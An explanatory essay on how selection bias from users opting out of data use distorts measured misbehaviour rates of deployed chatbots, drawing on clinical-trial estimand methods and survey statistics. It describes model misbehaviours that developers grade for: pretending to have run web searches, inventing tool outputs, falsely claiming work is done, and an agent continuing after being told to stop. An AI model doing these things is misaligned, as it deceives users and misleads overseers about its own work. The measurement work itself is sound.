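# Measuring how often a deployed AI model misbehaves when users can opt out of being observed

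## How misbehaviour is measured in real use, and what opting out changes

An AI model's misbehaviour rate is the share of its responses that show a defined undesired behaviour, such as claiming to have searched the web when it did not. Developers usually state the rate per 100,000 responses, but they can also count by conversation or by user. Tests written in advance cover only part of what people ask a chatbot to do, so developers estimate the rate from safety telemetry, meaning records of real use that they collect or analyse to detect harm or misbehaviour.

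Users can refuse the developer permission to use their conversations, and an employer or a default setting can refuse on their behalf. The published rate then covers only consenting users, meaning those whose conversations the developer may use for the measurement, and it may be wrong for users as a whole. Clinical researchers face a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial. Their best-known rule is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every participant in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards.

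Leaving out opted-out users biases the estimated misbehaviour rate for all users if the model misbehaves more or less often in their traffic than in the rest. The size of the bias depends on how much traffic is missing and how much its misbehaviour rate differs. Intention-to-treat analysis includes people who opted out, but it helps only if someone still records their outcomes.

### From a conversation to a rate

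*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI measure misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They also use this procedure to check forecasts made before release. They take a random sample of conversations from eligible traffic and pass each one to a grader, another AI model (GPT-5 Thinking) with written instructions for identifying a particular kind of misbehaviour. The grader labels only the last response in each conversation. If it flags K of N responses, the estimated rate is K/N, which the researchers multiply by 100,000 to get the rate per 100,000 responses. They fix the grader's instructions before counting so that the definition of misbehaviour cannot change after they see the results.

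The GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. Per 100,000 responses, the grader flagged 322.3 for presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicated it was not, 206.8 for misstating or inventing a tool's output, and 4.6 for praising or assisting extremist causes. Chance error is small for the common behaviours. If each response counts as an independent draw, the tool figure corresponds to about 1,450 flagged responses, with a 95% range of roughly 196 to 218 per 100,000. The extremism figure corresponds to only about 32 flagged responses, with a range of 3 to 6 per 100,000. A larger sample would narrow both ranges, but it would not correct for the absence of traffic that could never be sampled.

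The grader makes mistakes too, and with rare behaviours small ones matter. A grader that wrongly flags one clean response in 2,000 adds about 50 per 100,000 by itself, more than ten times the extremism rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a standard correction in their account of a similar system at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform:

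true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of real violations that the grader catches, and f is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. Both have to come from a separate set of items with trusted labels. Pinterest prefers to keep its main figure simple and track r and f over time. Correcting for grader error does not recover the traffic that is missing because users opted out.

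Williams and colleagues excluded users who opt out, using only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to be used for model improvement. They also left out temporary chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (the interface other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products) and the coding tool Codex. They dropped conversations with file attachments for technical reasons. They say their rates best represent the traffic that remained after this filtering. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, cites the company's privacy policy as the reason for using only data from users who allow model improvement.

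### Misbehaviour by the model and misuse by the user

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of model behaviour. Nine concern deception, poor conduct towards the user or awareness of being tested. These include "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, and telling the user that work is continuing in the background when it is not. The other 11 cover content that OpenAI's rules disallow, such as harassment, sexual content or help with violent crime.

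Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, distinguishes misuse by the user from misbehaviour by the model, and gives a borderline example. A user asked ChatGPT to polish a message pleading with someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The model first cautioned against asking for money and then complied. If the user went on to deceive someone with the message, Sheahan counts that as human misuse, which OpenAI handles under its usage policies and possibly with action against the account. Sheahan thinks the model's change of stance probably broke none of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, though that depends on whether the user had voiced an intent to scam.

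A model's measured rate of misbehaviour can depend on what users ask of it as well as on how it responds. "Non-violent wrongdoing", for instance, means complying with a request regarding illegal conduct, so it can occur only if somebody makes such a request. Two groups of users can therefore get different rates from the same model, which is why it matters who is missing from the sample. This matters less, but still matters, for a behaviour like inventing tool results, which requires no bad intent from the user but does require a task that calls for a tool.

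### Four choices that people call opting out

People use the phrase for at least four different choices, with different consequences. At OpenAI they work out as follows.

| Choice | Who makes it | Is the traffic in the misbehaviour sample? | Do automated safety checks run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing use of data for training | The user, or a default for business accounts | No | Yes |
| Temporary chat | The user, for one conversation | No | Yes |
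| Zero data retention | An organisation, with OpenAI's approval | No | Yes, though OpenAI keeps no text |
| Refusing all analysis | No ordinary setting exists | It would not be | They would stop |

Opting out most often means refusing to let one's chats be used for training. OpenAI staff may then no longer open the user's chats to improve model performance, but they may still open them to investigate abuse or a security incident. OpenAI does not use business and API customers' content to improve its models unless the organisation chooses to share it, so an office worker can be opted out without having made that choice. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if an opted-out user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, the whole conversation may still be used for training. If such conversations also entered a sample used to measure misbehaviour, they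 would poorly represent the user's other conversations, because people tend to give feedback when something has gone unusually well or badly.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable setting with an exception for safety. Its *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may analyse consumer chats flagged for safety review, and train its detection systems on them, even if the user hasn't allowed their chats to be used for model improvement. These chats are useful for catching abuse, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour because flagging selects suspicious conversations and doesn't count the ordinary ones.

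A temporary chat does not appear in the user's history and is not used to improve models. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* adds that the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and that turning off memory does not disable safety features. Users make this choice for each conversation, so someone who lets OpenAI use years of chats about recipes and spreadsheets can still use a temporary chat to discuss a crime or a breakdown. A comparison between users who consent and users who refuse would miss this selection within a single user's conversations.

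Zero data retention means that the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers can have their content excluded. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that still evaluate each interaction as it occurs. It also previews an extension, Private Safety Processing, that looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI then receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity. One example in the document is an AI agent that carries on after the user has told it to stop, which is misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by the user. Anthropic likewise keeps the results of its safety classifiers for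 customers with zero data retention, though it no longer offers the arrangement where customers can access certain of its models.

A stored signal holds much less information than a stored conversation. For the deception categories, Williams and colleagues used graders that read the model's private reasoning as well as its answer. Without the text, nobody can later regrade a conversation with a better grader or a new definition, so under zero data retention misbehaviour has to be measured when the model responds.

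If a user refused all analysis, no system would examine their conversations except to produce replies. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) treats monitoring for misuse as a separate purpose from improving models, and its data controls include no switch for it. The nearest option the policy offers is a right to object to processing based on the company's legitimate interests. At Anthropic, a refusal would have to cover both versions of Clio. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a system that extracts aggregate patterns of use without showing staff the raw conversations, and a safety version whose results authorised staff can link back to accounts.

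Current opt-outs remove conversations from misbehaviour estimates like OpenAI's, but automated safety checks still process those conversations. The provider lacks permission to use them to calculate a misbehaviour rate, and sometimes it has not stored the text.

### Intention-to-treat analysis and the estimand

Intention-to-treat analysis comes from randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways researchers cannot see, so they can attribute a later difference to the treatment. But some participants do not follow their assignment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Presence of Noncompliance*, use the example of a trial of early surgery to remove the adenoids and tonsils of children with sleep apnoea. Of the 226 children assigned to surgery, 210 had it, as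 did 16 of the 227 assigned to watchful waiting.

An intention-to-treat analysis ignores these crossings. With Y for the change in a child's score on a test of attention, and R = 1 or 0 for assignment to surgery or to waiting, it estimates

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y | R = 0],

the difference between the average outcomes of the groups as chance formed them. A per-protocol analysis compares only the children who followed the plan. With A = 1 or 0 for actually having surgery or not, it estimates

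E[Y | R = 1, A = 1] − E[Y | R = 0, A = 0].

That sounds closer to what a parent wants to know, but it drops 16 children from each side, and they weren't chosen at random. The ones who switched to surgery may have been getting worse. If so, the comparison partly reflects who switched, which brings back the self-selection that randomisation had removed. An as-treated analysis, which groups children by the treatment they received regardless of assignment, has the same weakness.

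All of this assumes that researchers know every child's score. In the trial, 30 children in the surgery group and 23 in the waiting group withdrew or fell out of contact, and a child who never returns for the test has no score to average. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Missing Data and Intention-to-Treat Analyses*, call it a common misconception that the method is unbiased regardless of missing data. An analyst who averages only the children who stayed must assume that those who left were no sicker or healthier in ways that affect the result, which the data cannot confirm.

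A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including the population it refers to. One estimand is the rate of invented tool results in all responses that GPT-5.4 gave in two weeks of March. Another is the same rate among ChatGPT users who allow model improvement, excluding temporary chats. A random sample of consenting users can be excellent for estimating the narrower quantity but poor for the broader one. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers who change their question because of a flaw in the study should weigh the change against the study's original goals. The same caution applies to a developer who set out to describe a whole deployment but ends up describing only the part it is allowed to observe.

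### What happens to the record when someone refuses

Whether the medical rule has anything to offer depends on what remains after a person says no. The possibilities are these:

- Recorded refusal: the person declines to take part, but the outcome still reaches the analyst. The child who skips surgery and comes back for the test belongs here. So would a chatbot user who refuses training while the provider still runs a misbehaviour grader on the responses and keeps the count.
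- Unrecorded refusal: the person declines and nobody records the outcome. The child who never returns is the medical example. For the purpose of a misbehaviour rate, so is every user whom OpenAI's sampling rule excludes, even though the model goes on answering that user's questions.
- Departure: the person stops using the product, and there are no further responses to grade.

Intention-to-treat analysis requires refusals to be recorded. If they aren't, the analyst must either make assumptions about the missing data or collect it.

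A user who stops using the model adds nothing to the number of misbehaving responses or to the total, so a rate per response served has no missing data. However, the mix of remaining users may have changed. If people who catch a model inventing facts tend to give up on it, the later traffic comes from people who ask less revealing questions or mind invented facts less, and the rate can fall with no improvement in the model. There is some evidence for this concern. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, which links misbehaviour to annoyance but does not measure how many annoyed users leave.

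### Why a single rate has no intention-to-treat analysis

Intention-to-treat is a rule for comparing randomly assigned groups. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to a single rate, such as a developer's report that GPT-5.4 misstated tool results 206.8 times per 100,000 responses. Nobody assigned users to a treatment, so there is no assignment to respect and no balance between groups to protect. A developer who invoked intention-to-treat for such a figure would wrongly imply that it had the support of randomisation.

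The part of the idea that carries over is deciding who counts before looking at what they chose to do. For a single rate, that means counting all the traffic the model served. The result would describe the deployment correctly if the grader works equally well on every kind of traffic, but it would not show why the rate was high or low.

Pinterest's system comes close to this in another industry. Dobi and colleagues estimate the share of all views on a given day that went to content violating a policy. They draw a probability sample from everything that received at least one view, have a language model label it, and weight the results to represent all views. They do not rely on user reports alone, partly because people seldom report content they went looking for. If an item lacks the risk score that guides the sampling, they fill in a typical value so that the item stays eligible. Using this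 method for chatbots assumes that the provider is allowed to run a grader on every conversation. Pinterest logs the views and can label whatever it shows, but an AI developer would have to grade conversations whose users have refused to let them be used for model improvement. For customers with zero data retention, it would also have to finish grading before the text is deleted.

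## The case that leaving out opted-out users biases the rate

If a developer grades only consenting users' conversations but reports the result as the rate for its whole deployment, it assumes that the model misbehaves equally often with users who opted out. The developer cannot confirm this from the observed sample, however large it is. The assumption might be wrong for several ordinary reasons, and simple arithmetic gives the resulting error.

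### The size of the error

Let p be the observed share, the fraction of all the model's responses that comes from consenting users. Let k be the relative rate, the misbehaviour rate in unobserved traffic divided by the rate in observed traffic. The rate for the whole deployment is the average of the two rates, weighted by traffic:

overall rate = p × observed rate + (1 − p) × unobserved rate

Since the unobserved rate is k times the observed rate, this becomes

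overall rate = observed rate × (p + (1 − p)k)

Subtracting the overall rate from the observed rate gives the bias of a figure based on consenting users alone:

bias = (1 − p) × (observed rate − unobserved rate)

The bias is zero only if p = 1, meaning no traffic is missing, or k = 1, meaning the missing traffic has the same rate as the rest.

Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking (the pretended web searches) in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. If we round this to 35 and assume, purely for illustration, that p is 0.8, the overall rate is 49 when opted-out users meet the behaviour three times as often as other users (k = 3), and 31.5 when they meet it half as often (k = 0.5). For the overall rate to be double the published one, k would have to be 6. The overall rate cannot fall below 28, its value if opted-out users never meet the behaviour, but it could be far above 35 if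 they meet it much more often.

At this rate, a sample of 700,000 responses would contain about 245 flagged ones, giving a 95% sampling interval of about 31 to 39 per 100,000. That interval accounts only for random sampling error among consenting users. With p at 0.8, the overall rate falls outside it if k is above about 1.6 or below about 0.4. A sample ten times larger would narrow the interval to about 34 to 36, and the overall rate would fall outside it even at k = 0.5.

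### Why a larger sample does not help

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for this kind of error. Score each response in the deployment 1 if the model misbehaved and 0 if it did not, and call the score G. Let R be 1 if the response entered the data and 0 otherwise. The average score in the data is the mean of R × G divided by the mean of R. Subtract the average of G over the whole deployment, and what remains is the covariance of R and G divided by the mean of R. Writing the covariance in terms of a correlation gives

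error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between misbehaving and being included in the data, f is the fraction of all responses included, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The identity holds however the data was collected, as long as the scores are correct.

In a random sample, ρ is tiny and shrinks as the population grows, which is why a poll of a thousand people can describe a country. When people select themselves, ρ no longer shrinks as the population grows. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

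The running example shows the same effect, though a smaller one. If all consenting traffic counts as the data, so that f = 0.8, and k = 3, a correlation of only about −0.013 turns a true rate of 49 per 100,000 into an observed 35. The estimate from 700,000 graded responses is then about as accurate as one from 24,000 responses drawn at random from all users. The loss is greater for more common behaviours. For statements that GPT-5.4's own reasoning contradicted, which occurred at a rate of 322.3 per 100,000, the same k would make 700,000 responses about as accurate as a random sample of 2,700.

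Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, had a rare chance to test the identity because official counts of first COVID-19 doses gave them something close to the true rate. They compared three surveys of American adults. Delphi-Facebook, which recruited through Facebook's news feed, collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points by mid-May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses a wave, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4.2 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, Delphi-Facebook's weekly estimates were about as accurate as those from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

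Two of the three other small or medium surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at also missed the official figure, so small surveys are not automatically better. The survey errors also don't carry over to chatbots at full size. Delphi-Facebook got responses from roughly one adult in a thousand each week, which makes the middle term of the identity about 32. If a developer can observe 80% of its traffic, that term is 0.5, so the same correlation produces about a sixtieth of the error. This holds even if the developer grades only a small random sample of what it can observe. Bradley and colleagues explain that a sample drawn in stages inherits its bias from the stage that stopped it being representative. Here that stage is the consent filter, and the random draw afterwards adds only chance error.

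The surveys' errors grew from a few points in January to double digits in May, so the two large surveys also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising. The bias from leaving out opted-out users could change over time too, so a developer cannot assume it will cancel out when tracking changes in a rate. Researchers could detect the surveys' errors only because official counts existed. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the usage reports that AI companies publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Williams and colleagues check their pre-release forecasts against rates measured after release, but both come from consenting users, so close agreement between them is not evidence about other users.

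### How opted-out traffic could differ

Opted-out users may ask for different things. Suppose some behaviour occurs only when people discuss their health, and that such conversations make up 10% of consenting traffic and 20% of opted-out traffic. Then k is 2 and the overall rate in the running example is 42, even though the model behaves the same way towards everyone who raises the subject. If the behaviour also occurs elsewhere but is three times as common in health conversations, k falls to about 1.17 and the overall rate to 36.2. A trait biases the rate only if it is linked to both opting out and misbehaviour. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2019) uses the same two links to derive limits on selection bias in epidemiology. For a topic alone to produce a k of 3, it would have to come up at least three times as often among opted-out users as among consenting ones.

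Changes in traffic can matter nearly as much. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment and from the earlier GPT-5.2 deployment. Changing the prompts made at most about a 2.5-fold difference in any of their 20 categories. The two sets of prompts came from different months, not from users who consented and users who refused, so the figure indicates only how much a different mix of requests can matter.

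Sensitive topics are the most obvious reason to expect a different mix. *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction* (Chen, Hartmann and West, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of a browser developer counting how often people use private browsing. Users who refuse to share usage data probably care more about privacy and browse privately more, so the developer would underestimate the feature's use. A chatbot user might likewise refuse because of what they plan to discuss. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 American women, some of whom feared that asking about abortion from an address in Texas could flag them as criminals. Others thought reproductive health too ordinary to hide, and one compared the use of her chats for training to a research assistant taking notes in a doctor's office. A worried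 user might also never raise the subject with the chatbot, and opted-out traffic would then contain less of it.

Leaving out opted-out users can also bias the rate because many business users are opted out by default, which may have little to do with their attitudes to privacy. OpenAI acknowledges that its public statistics on ChatGPT use, *Signals individual data* (2026), probably underrepresent business and technical use because they leave out enterprise accounts and Codex. Such use presumably includes more long tasks, in which a model can claim to have finished something it has not, and less companionship, in which a model can encourage emotional dependence. GPT-5.4's measured rates for these behaviours were 259.1 and 32.1 per 100,000 responses, respectively. Leaving out business and technical users could therefore make the published rate of false completion claims too low and the rate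 of encouraging emotional dependence too high.

Young and vulnerable users may also be missing from the data. According to *Download data and methodology*, OpenAI's usage statistics exclude people who opted out of training, people who give an age under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. Collecting conversations from volunteers creates a similar gap. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after removing role play and very short exchanges. The paper cautions that donors choose what to share. Someone whose chatbot encouraged a delusion might be too ashamed to share that conversation, or might be especially keen for researchers to see it. A person in crisis might open a temporary chat, or might never think about settings.

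Finally, people may withdraw a conversation because the model misbehaved in it. Suppose users delete 2% of their ordinary conversations but 20% of those in which they caught the model misbehaving. Deletion then removes about 2% of all conversations but a fifth of the incidents, so the measured rate is about 18% too low. In the formula, p is 0.98 and k is about 12. Switching off data sharing after a bad experience biases the rate less, because it hides the user's later conversations whether or not anything goes wrong in them. Both effects depend on users noticing the misbehaviour, so they would mostly not apply to calculator hacking, where the user believes the model really searched the web. In a comparison of two models, such reactions could make the worse one look better than it is.

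### Why the direction is unknown

People who share their conversations can be unusual, so k may not be above 1 even if some people opt out because they have something to hide. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses a public collection of a million conversations from sites where people came to try out and compare models in 2023, and finds many adversarial and explicit prompts early in the sessions. If people who like provoking a model are also relaxed about being recorded, the observed rate will be too high. WildChat, a public dataset whose users agreed to the release of their chats, is skewed in a different way. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that power users are more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

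It is also unclear which way heavy use would bias the rate. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey by a company that sells privacy products, found that 56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people, compared with a third of all users. Enthusiasts may be more likely than others to find the opt-out setting and use it, which would leave these conversations underrepresented in the sample. But they may also be more comfortable with AI companies and leave sharing on, in which case the sample would include too many of them.

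Researchers who design markets for personal data face the same uncertainty. In *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2021) studied how an analyst should pay people for data when those most reluctant to share it may differ from the rest. Their example is a health platform that asks users their weight and gets answers mostly from lighter ones. Because the analyst does not know how reluctance to share relates to the data, the researchers designed payments for the worst possible relationship. In the surveys that Chen and colleagues cite, participants were healthier, better educated or more sexually liberal than people who declined. None of those traits clearly implies a higher or lower rate of chatbot misbehaviour.

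### Responses, conversations and users

The bias also depends on whether the developer counts users or messages. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, a news report, gives the company's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' messages rather than the model's conduct, but misbehaviour rates also depend on the unit counted.

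Suppose 80 of 100 users consent and receive 100 responses each in a month, while the 20 who opt out receive 300 each. In both groups, the model misbehaves 35 times per 100,000 responses, and incidents are independent. Leaving out the opted-out users doesn't bias the rate per response, because k is 1. But about 3.4% of consenting users encounter at least one incident, compared with 10% of opted-out users and 4.7% of all users. A developer that published the consenting users' figure as the figure for all users would understate the share affected by more than a quarter.

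For a rate per conversation, k depends on how the heavier users reach their 300 responses. It stays at 1 if they hold more conversations of the usual length, but rises if they hold longer ones, because each conversation then gives the model more chances to misbehave. OpenAI saw a milder effect of this kind in its usage statistics, where some of the reported shares changed when it drew messages uniformly instead of drawing one from each sampled conversation.

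The observed share changes with the unit as well. In this example 80% of users consent, but they account for only 57% of responses.

### When few people refuse

The main objection to this argument is that the bias is too small to matter if few people opt out. The formula partly supports this objection. The table gives the overall rate per 100,000 responses when the observed rate is 35.

| Observed share (p) | k = 0.5 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
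|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| 0.95 | 34.1 | 38.5 | 50.8 |
| 0.80 | 31.5 | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| 0.50 | 26.3 | 70.0 | 192.5 |

For the overall rate to be double the published one, k has to be 1 + 1/(1 − p), which is 21 when p is 0.95 and 101 when p is 0.99. OpenAI considers changes of at least 1.5-fold the most important to forecast correctly, and even an error of that size would require k to be 11 when 5% of traffic is missing. For a common behaviour that most kinds of user encounter, a developer that observes 95% or more of its responses can reasonably call the bias minor.

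But the reply is weaker than it looks, because p has to be a share of all responses in the deployment that the rate is meant to describe. A developer might find that only 5% of individual users have switched off data sharing, yet be missing far more than 5% of its traffic once it counts temporary chats, heavy users and the businesses that are opted out by default. If the rate is meant to cover only individual accounts, p excludes the business traffic but still includes the temporary chats.

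A small missing share is also less reassuring for behaviours that are rare and concentrated in a few situations, since k can then be very large. In the extreme case, a behaviour might never occur among consenting users but occur 100 times per 100,000 responses in the missing 1%. The published rate would be zero, but the overall rate would be 1 per 100,000, or 10,000 incidents in a deployment of a billion responses.

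## The case that a rate for consenting users is correct for a narrower group

A rate measured on consenting users can be correct for those users even if it is wrong for users as a whole. A developer can defend its figure by arguing that leaving out users who opted out narrowed the question but did not make the answer wrong. On this view, the only error is reading the figure as covering the whole deployment.

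### Two questions about one behaviour

Drug regulators and companies have agreed, through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), on rules for stating which question a clinical trial answers. Under ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), researchers define the estimand, the quantity the trial is meant to estimate, before they design the trial. They specify the treatment, the patients, the outcome for each patient and how to summarise the outcomes across patients. They also decide how to handle events after treatment begins, such as a patient stopping the drug, that change what the outcome means.

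Cro's *Overview Of The ICH E9(R1) Addendum & The Estimand Framework* uses the example of a 12-week trial of a new eczema drug in which patients may take rescue medication if needed. Researchers could ask how well the drug works regardless of whether patients take rescue medication, or how well it would work if no rescue medication were available. The two questions can have different correct answers.

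ICH wrote its rules for the effects of treatments, and a misbehaviour rate is not a treatment effect. What carries over is the discipline of naming the population, the outcome and the summary. For GPT-5.4's misstated or invented tool outputs, two estimands would look like this:

| | All traffic | Analysable traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Every response GPT-5.4 gave in two weeks of March 2026, in any product | Its responses in the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI's filters let through in those weeks |
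| Outcome | Whether the response misstates or invents a tool's output | The same |
| Summary | Cases per 100,000 responses | The same |
| Opting out | Makes no difference to whether a response counts | Removes the response from the population |

In symbols, with G again 1 for a response that misbehaves and 0 for any other, let T be the set of all responses and A the set of analysable ones:

rate in all traffic = 100,000 × (sum of G over T) / (number of responses in T)

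rate in analysable traffic = 100,000 × (sum of G over A) / (number of responses in A)

The published figure of 206.8 estimates the rate in analysable traffic. ICH counts data as missing only if it matters for the chosen estimand and nobody collected it. Opted-out responses are therefore missing data if the developer wanted the rate in all traffic, but the rate in analysable traffic doesn't include them and needs no correction for them.

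The ICH guideline also lends this position some support, because it leaves open whether intention-to-treat analysis always estimates the effect that matters most for a decision. If trial researchers may sometimes estimate an effect without counting every participant in the group they were assigned to, a developer may presumably estimate a rate for only part of its traffic.

### When the narrower question is a fair one

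The same guideline limits how far a developer can take this defence. ICH wants researchers to move from the objective to the estimand and only then to the data, so that the data they happen to collect do not determine what they claim to study. Cro also warns against working from the bottom up, and notes that the target population is not the same as the population analysed. By that standard, "the rate among users we could observe" is a poor estimand if the developer chose it only because those users could be observed.

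A rate for a narrower group is useful if someone would have wanted it even if every user could be observed. For example, a team that has changed ChatGPT's search tool may want to know whether false claims of searching became less common in ordinary consumer chats, and a sample of consumer chats can answer that fairly well. The same sample is much less useful to a hospital choosing an enterprise product, and a regulator who wants the total number of incidents needs the rate in all traffic.

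ICH allows researchers to change the estimand when they cannot estimate the first one reliably. In one such case, where they fall back on an estimand that ignores events such as extra medication, it recommends that they also present the more relevant estimate and discuss that estimate's limitations. When results apply only to patients who would react to treatment in a certain way, it advises reporting the proportion of such patients. A developer following the same advice would publish its misbehaviour rate with the observed share p and its best estimate for the whole deployment, however uncertain. Without p, an outsider cannot work out how different the unobserved traffic would have to be to change the conclusion.

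The timing of a user's choice also matters. ICH allows a population defined by a characteristic measured at the start, but warns against comparing groups formed by what patients did after treatment began. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is whether the user chose before or after the response. OpenAI's training opt-out applies to new conversations, so it usually settles whether a response is eligible before the model gives it. Opening a temporary chat does the same. Deleting a conversation comes afterwards and may be a reaction to what the model did. The conversations that users kept are a definable group, but few people would want a misbehaviour rate for that group, because users may already have deleted some of the misbehaviour.

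This fault can be worse in public datasets. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of volunteered chats. The released version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. A harassment rate calculated from it would be too low even for the narrower group of people who volunteered, because the filter removes conversations partly based on the outcome being measured.

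### Whether science needs representative samples

In *Why Representativeness Should Be Avoided*, the epidemiologists Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) made a broader case against worrying about who is in a sample. They argued that scientists mostly want to know how causes work, and that they generalise by understanding the mechanism rather than by matching a sample to a population. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied smoking and death among male British doctors, who differed from the world's smokers in sex, class, nationality and much else. Their findings still applied widely, because tobacco smoke affects doctors' lungs the same way it affects other people's. A uniform group can even help, since it leaves fewer differences that could explain the result.

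Some questions about AI misbehaviour are of this type. A developer might want to know whether rewarding a model during training for using its browser causes it to pretend to search. The developer could train one version with that reward and one without, give both the same prompts from consenting users, and compare how often each pretends to search. The prompts would not have to be representative of those in deployment, as long as they triggered the behaviour in the same way as other people's prompts.

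A misbehaviour rate, unlike a causal effect, describes a particular population. Doll and Hill could learn from doctors that smoking kills, but not what share of British adults smoked. Rothman and colleagues themselves accepted that a survey meant to describe a particular population needs to represent it.

The same holds for a model that invents tool results only when a task calls for a tool. If it does so equally often on such tasks for all users, a researcher could learn that frequency from consenting users alone. But the overall rate also depends on how often users request such tasks, and a researcher can't learn how often opted-out users do so by studying consenting ones.

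Rothman and colleagues' argument can justify studying consenting users to learn why a model misbehaves, but it gives little support to a published rate for the whole deployment. It gives some reason to publish rates by type of task, which are more likely than the overall rate to hold for other users.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) shows a deliberate trade of this kind. Its researchers sampled chatbot users country by country, which made countries easier to compare but left the results unrepresentative of overall use. They also required at least five separate interactions between April and September 2024, which excluded the many people who tried the chatbot only a few times. The unequal sampling is easy to correct if the researchers know each country's share of traffic, but the effect of the five-interaction rule is harder to correct because they have no data on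 what the occasional users did.

### Who is in and out of published studies

If a rate is correct for a narrower group, readers need to know which group, and "consenting users" is often too broad a description. The sample that Williams and colleagues drew covers only the Thinking versions of the GPT-5 models, which reason before they answer. It also leaves out many conversations from people who did consent, including any with a file attachment, so a consenting user who mostly uploads PDFs is barely represented.

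Anthropic defined its populations differently when it let three outside groups study the use of Claude in 2026. Claude read the conversations and answered the researchers' questions about them, and the groups received only aggregated results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), teams at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 sessions with the coding tool Claude Code. All the conversations and sessions took place in April and May 2026 on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic specifies that the Claude Code sample came from consumers who had opted in to model improvement, but for the Claude.ai samples it gives the plans and not the training setting. The two products' populations may therefore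 differ in consent as well as in use.

After sampling, Anthropic also redacted or removed groups of similar conversations that made up between 3% and 4.3% of each sample, in some cases because the descriptions revealed how users had got around its safeguards. That is a reasonable precaution, but it withholds material that is relevant to studying misuse.

The best-known study of chatbot use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers only consumer plans (OpenAI, *How people are using ChatGPT*). The researchers drew conversations at random and picked one message from each, so a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected than one in a short conversation. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the use the first study left out, sorting about 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages by type of work.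 Its sample was also selected, because it included only organisations still active 26 weeks after adopting the product.

Other researchers collect chats directly from users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the full ChatGPT histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported for payment. These exports could include chats that users had kept out of training, which OpenAI's own sample would miss. But they come only from crowdworkers willing to sell their histories, whom the study describes as a convenience sample.

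| Study | Traffic included | Traffic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations with Thinking models, from users who allow model improvement | Temporary chats, employees, Enterprise, API, Codex, file attachments |
| Anthropic, Claude.ai samples | Free, Pro and Max plans | Team, Enterprise, API |
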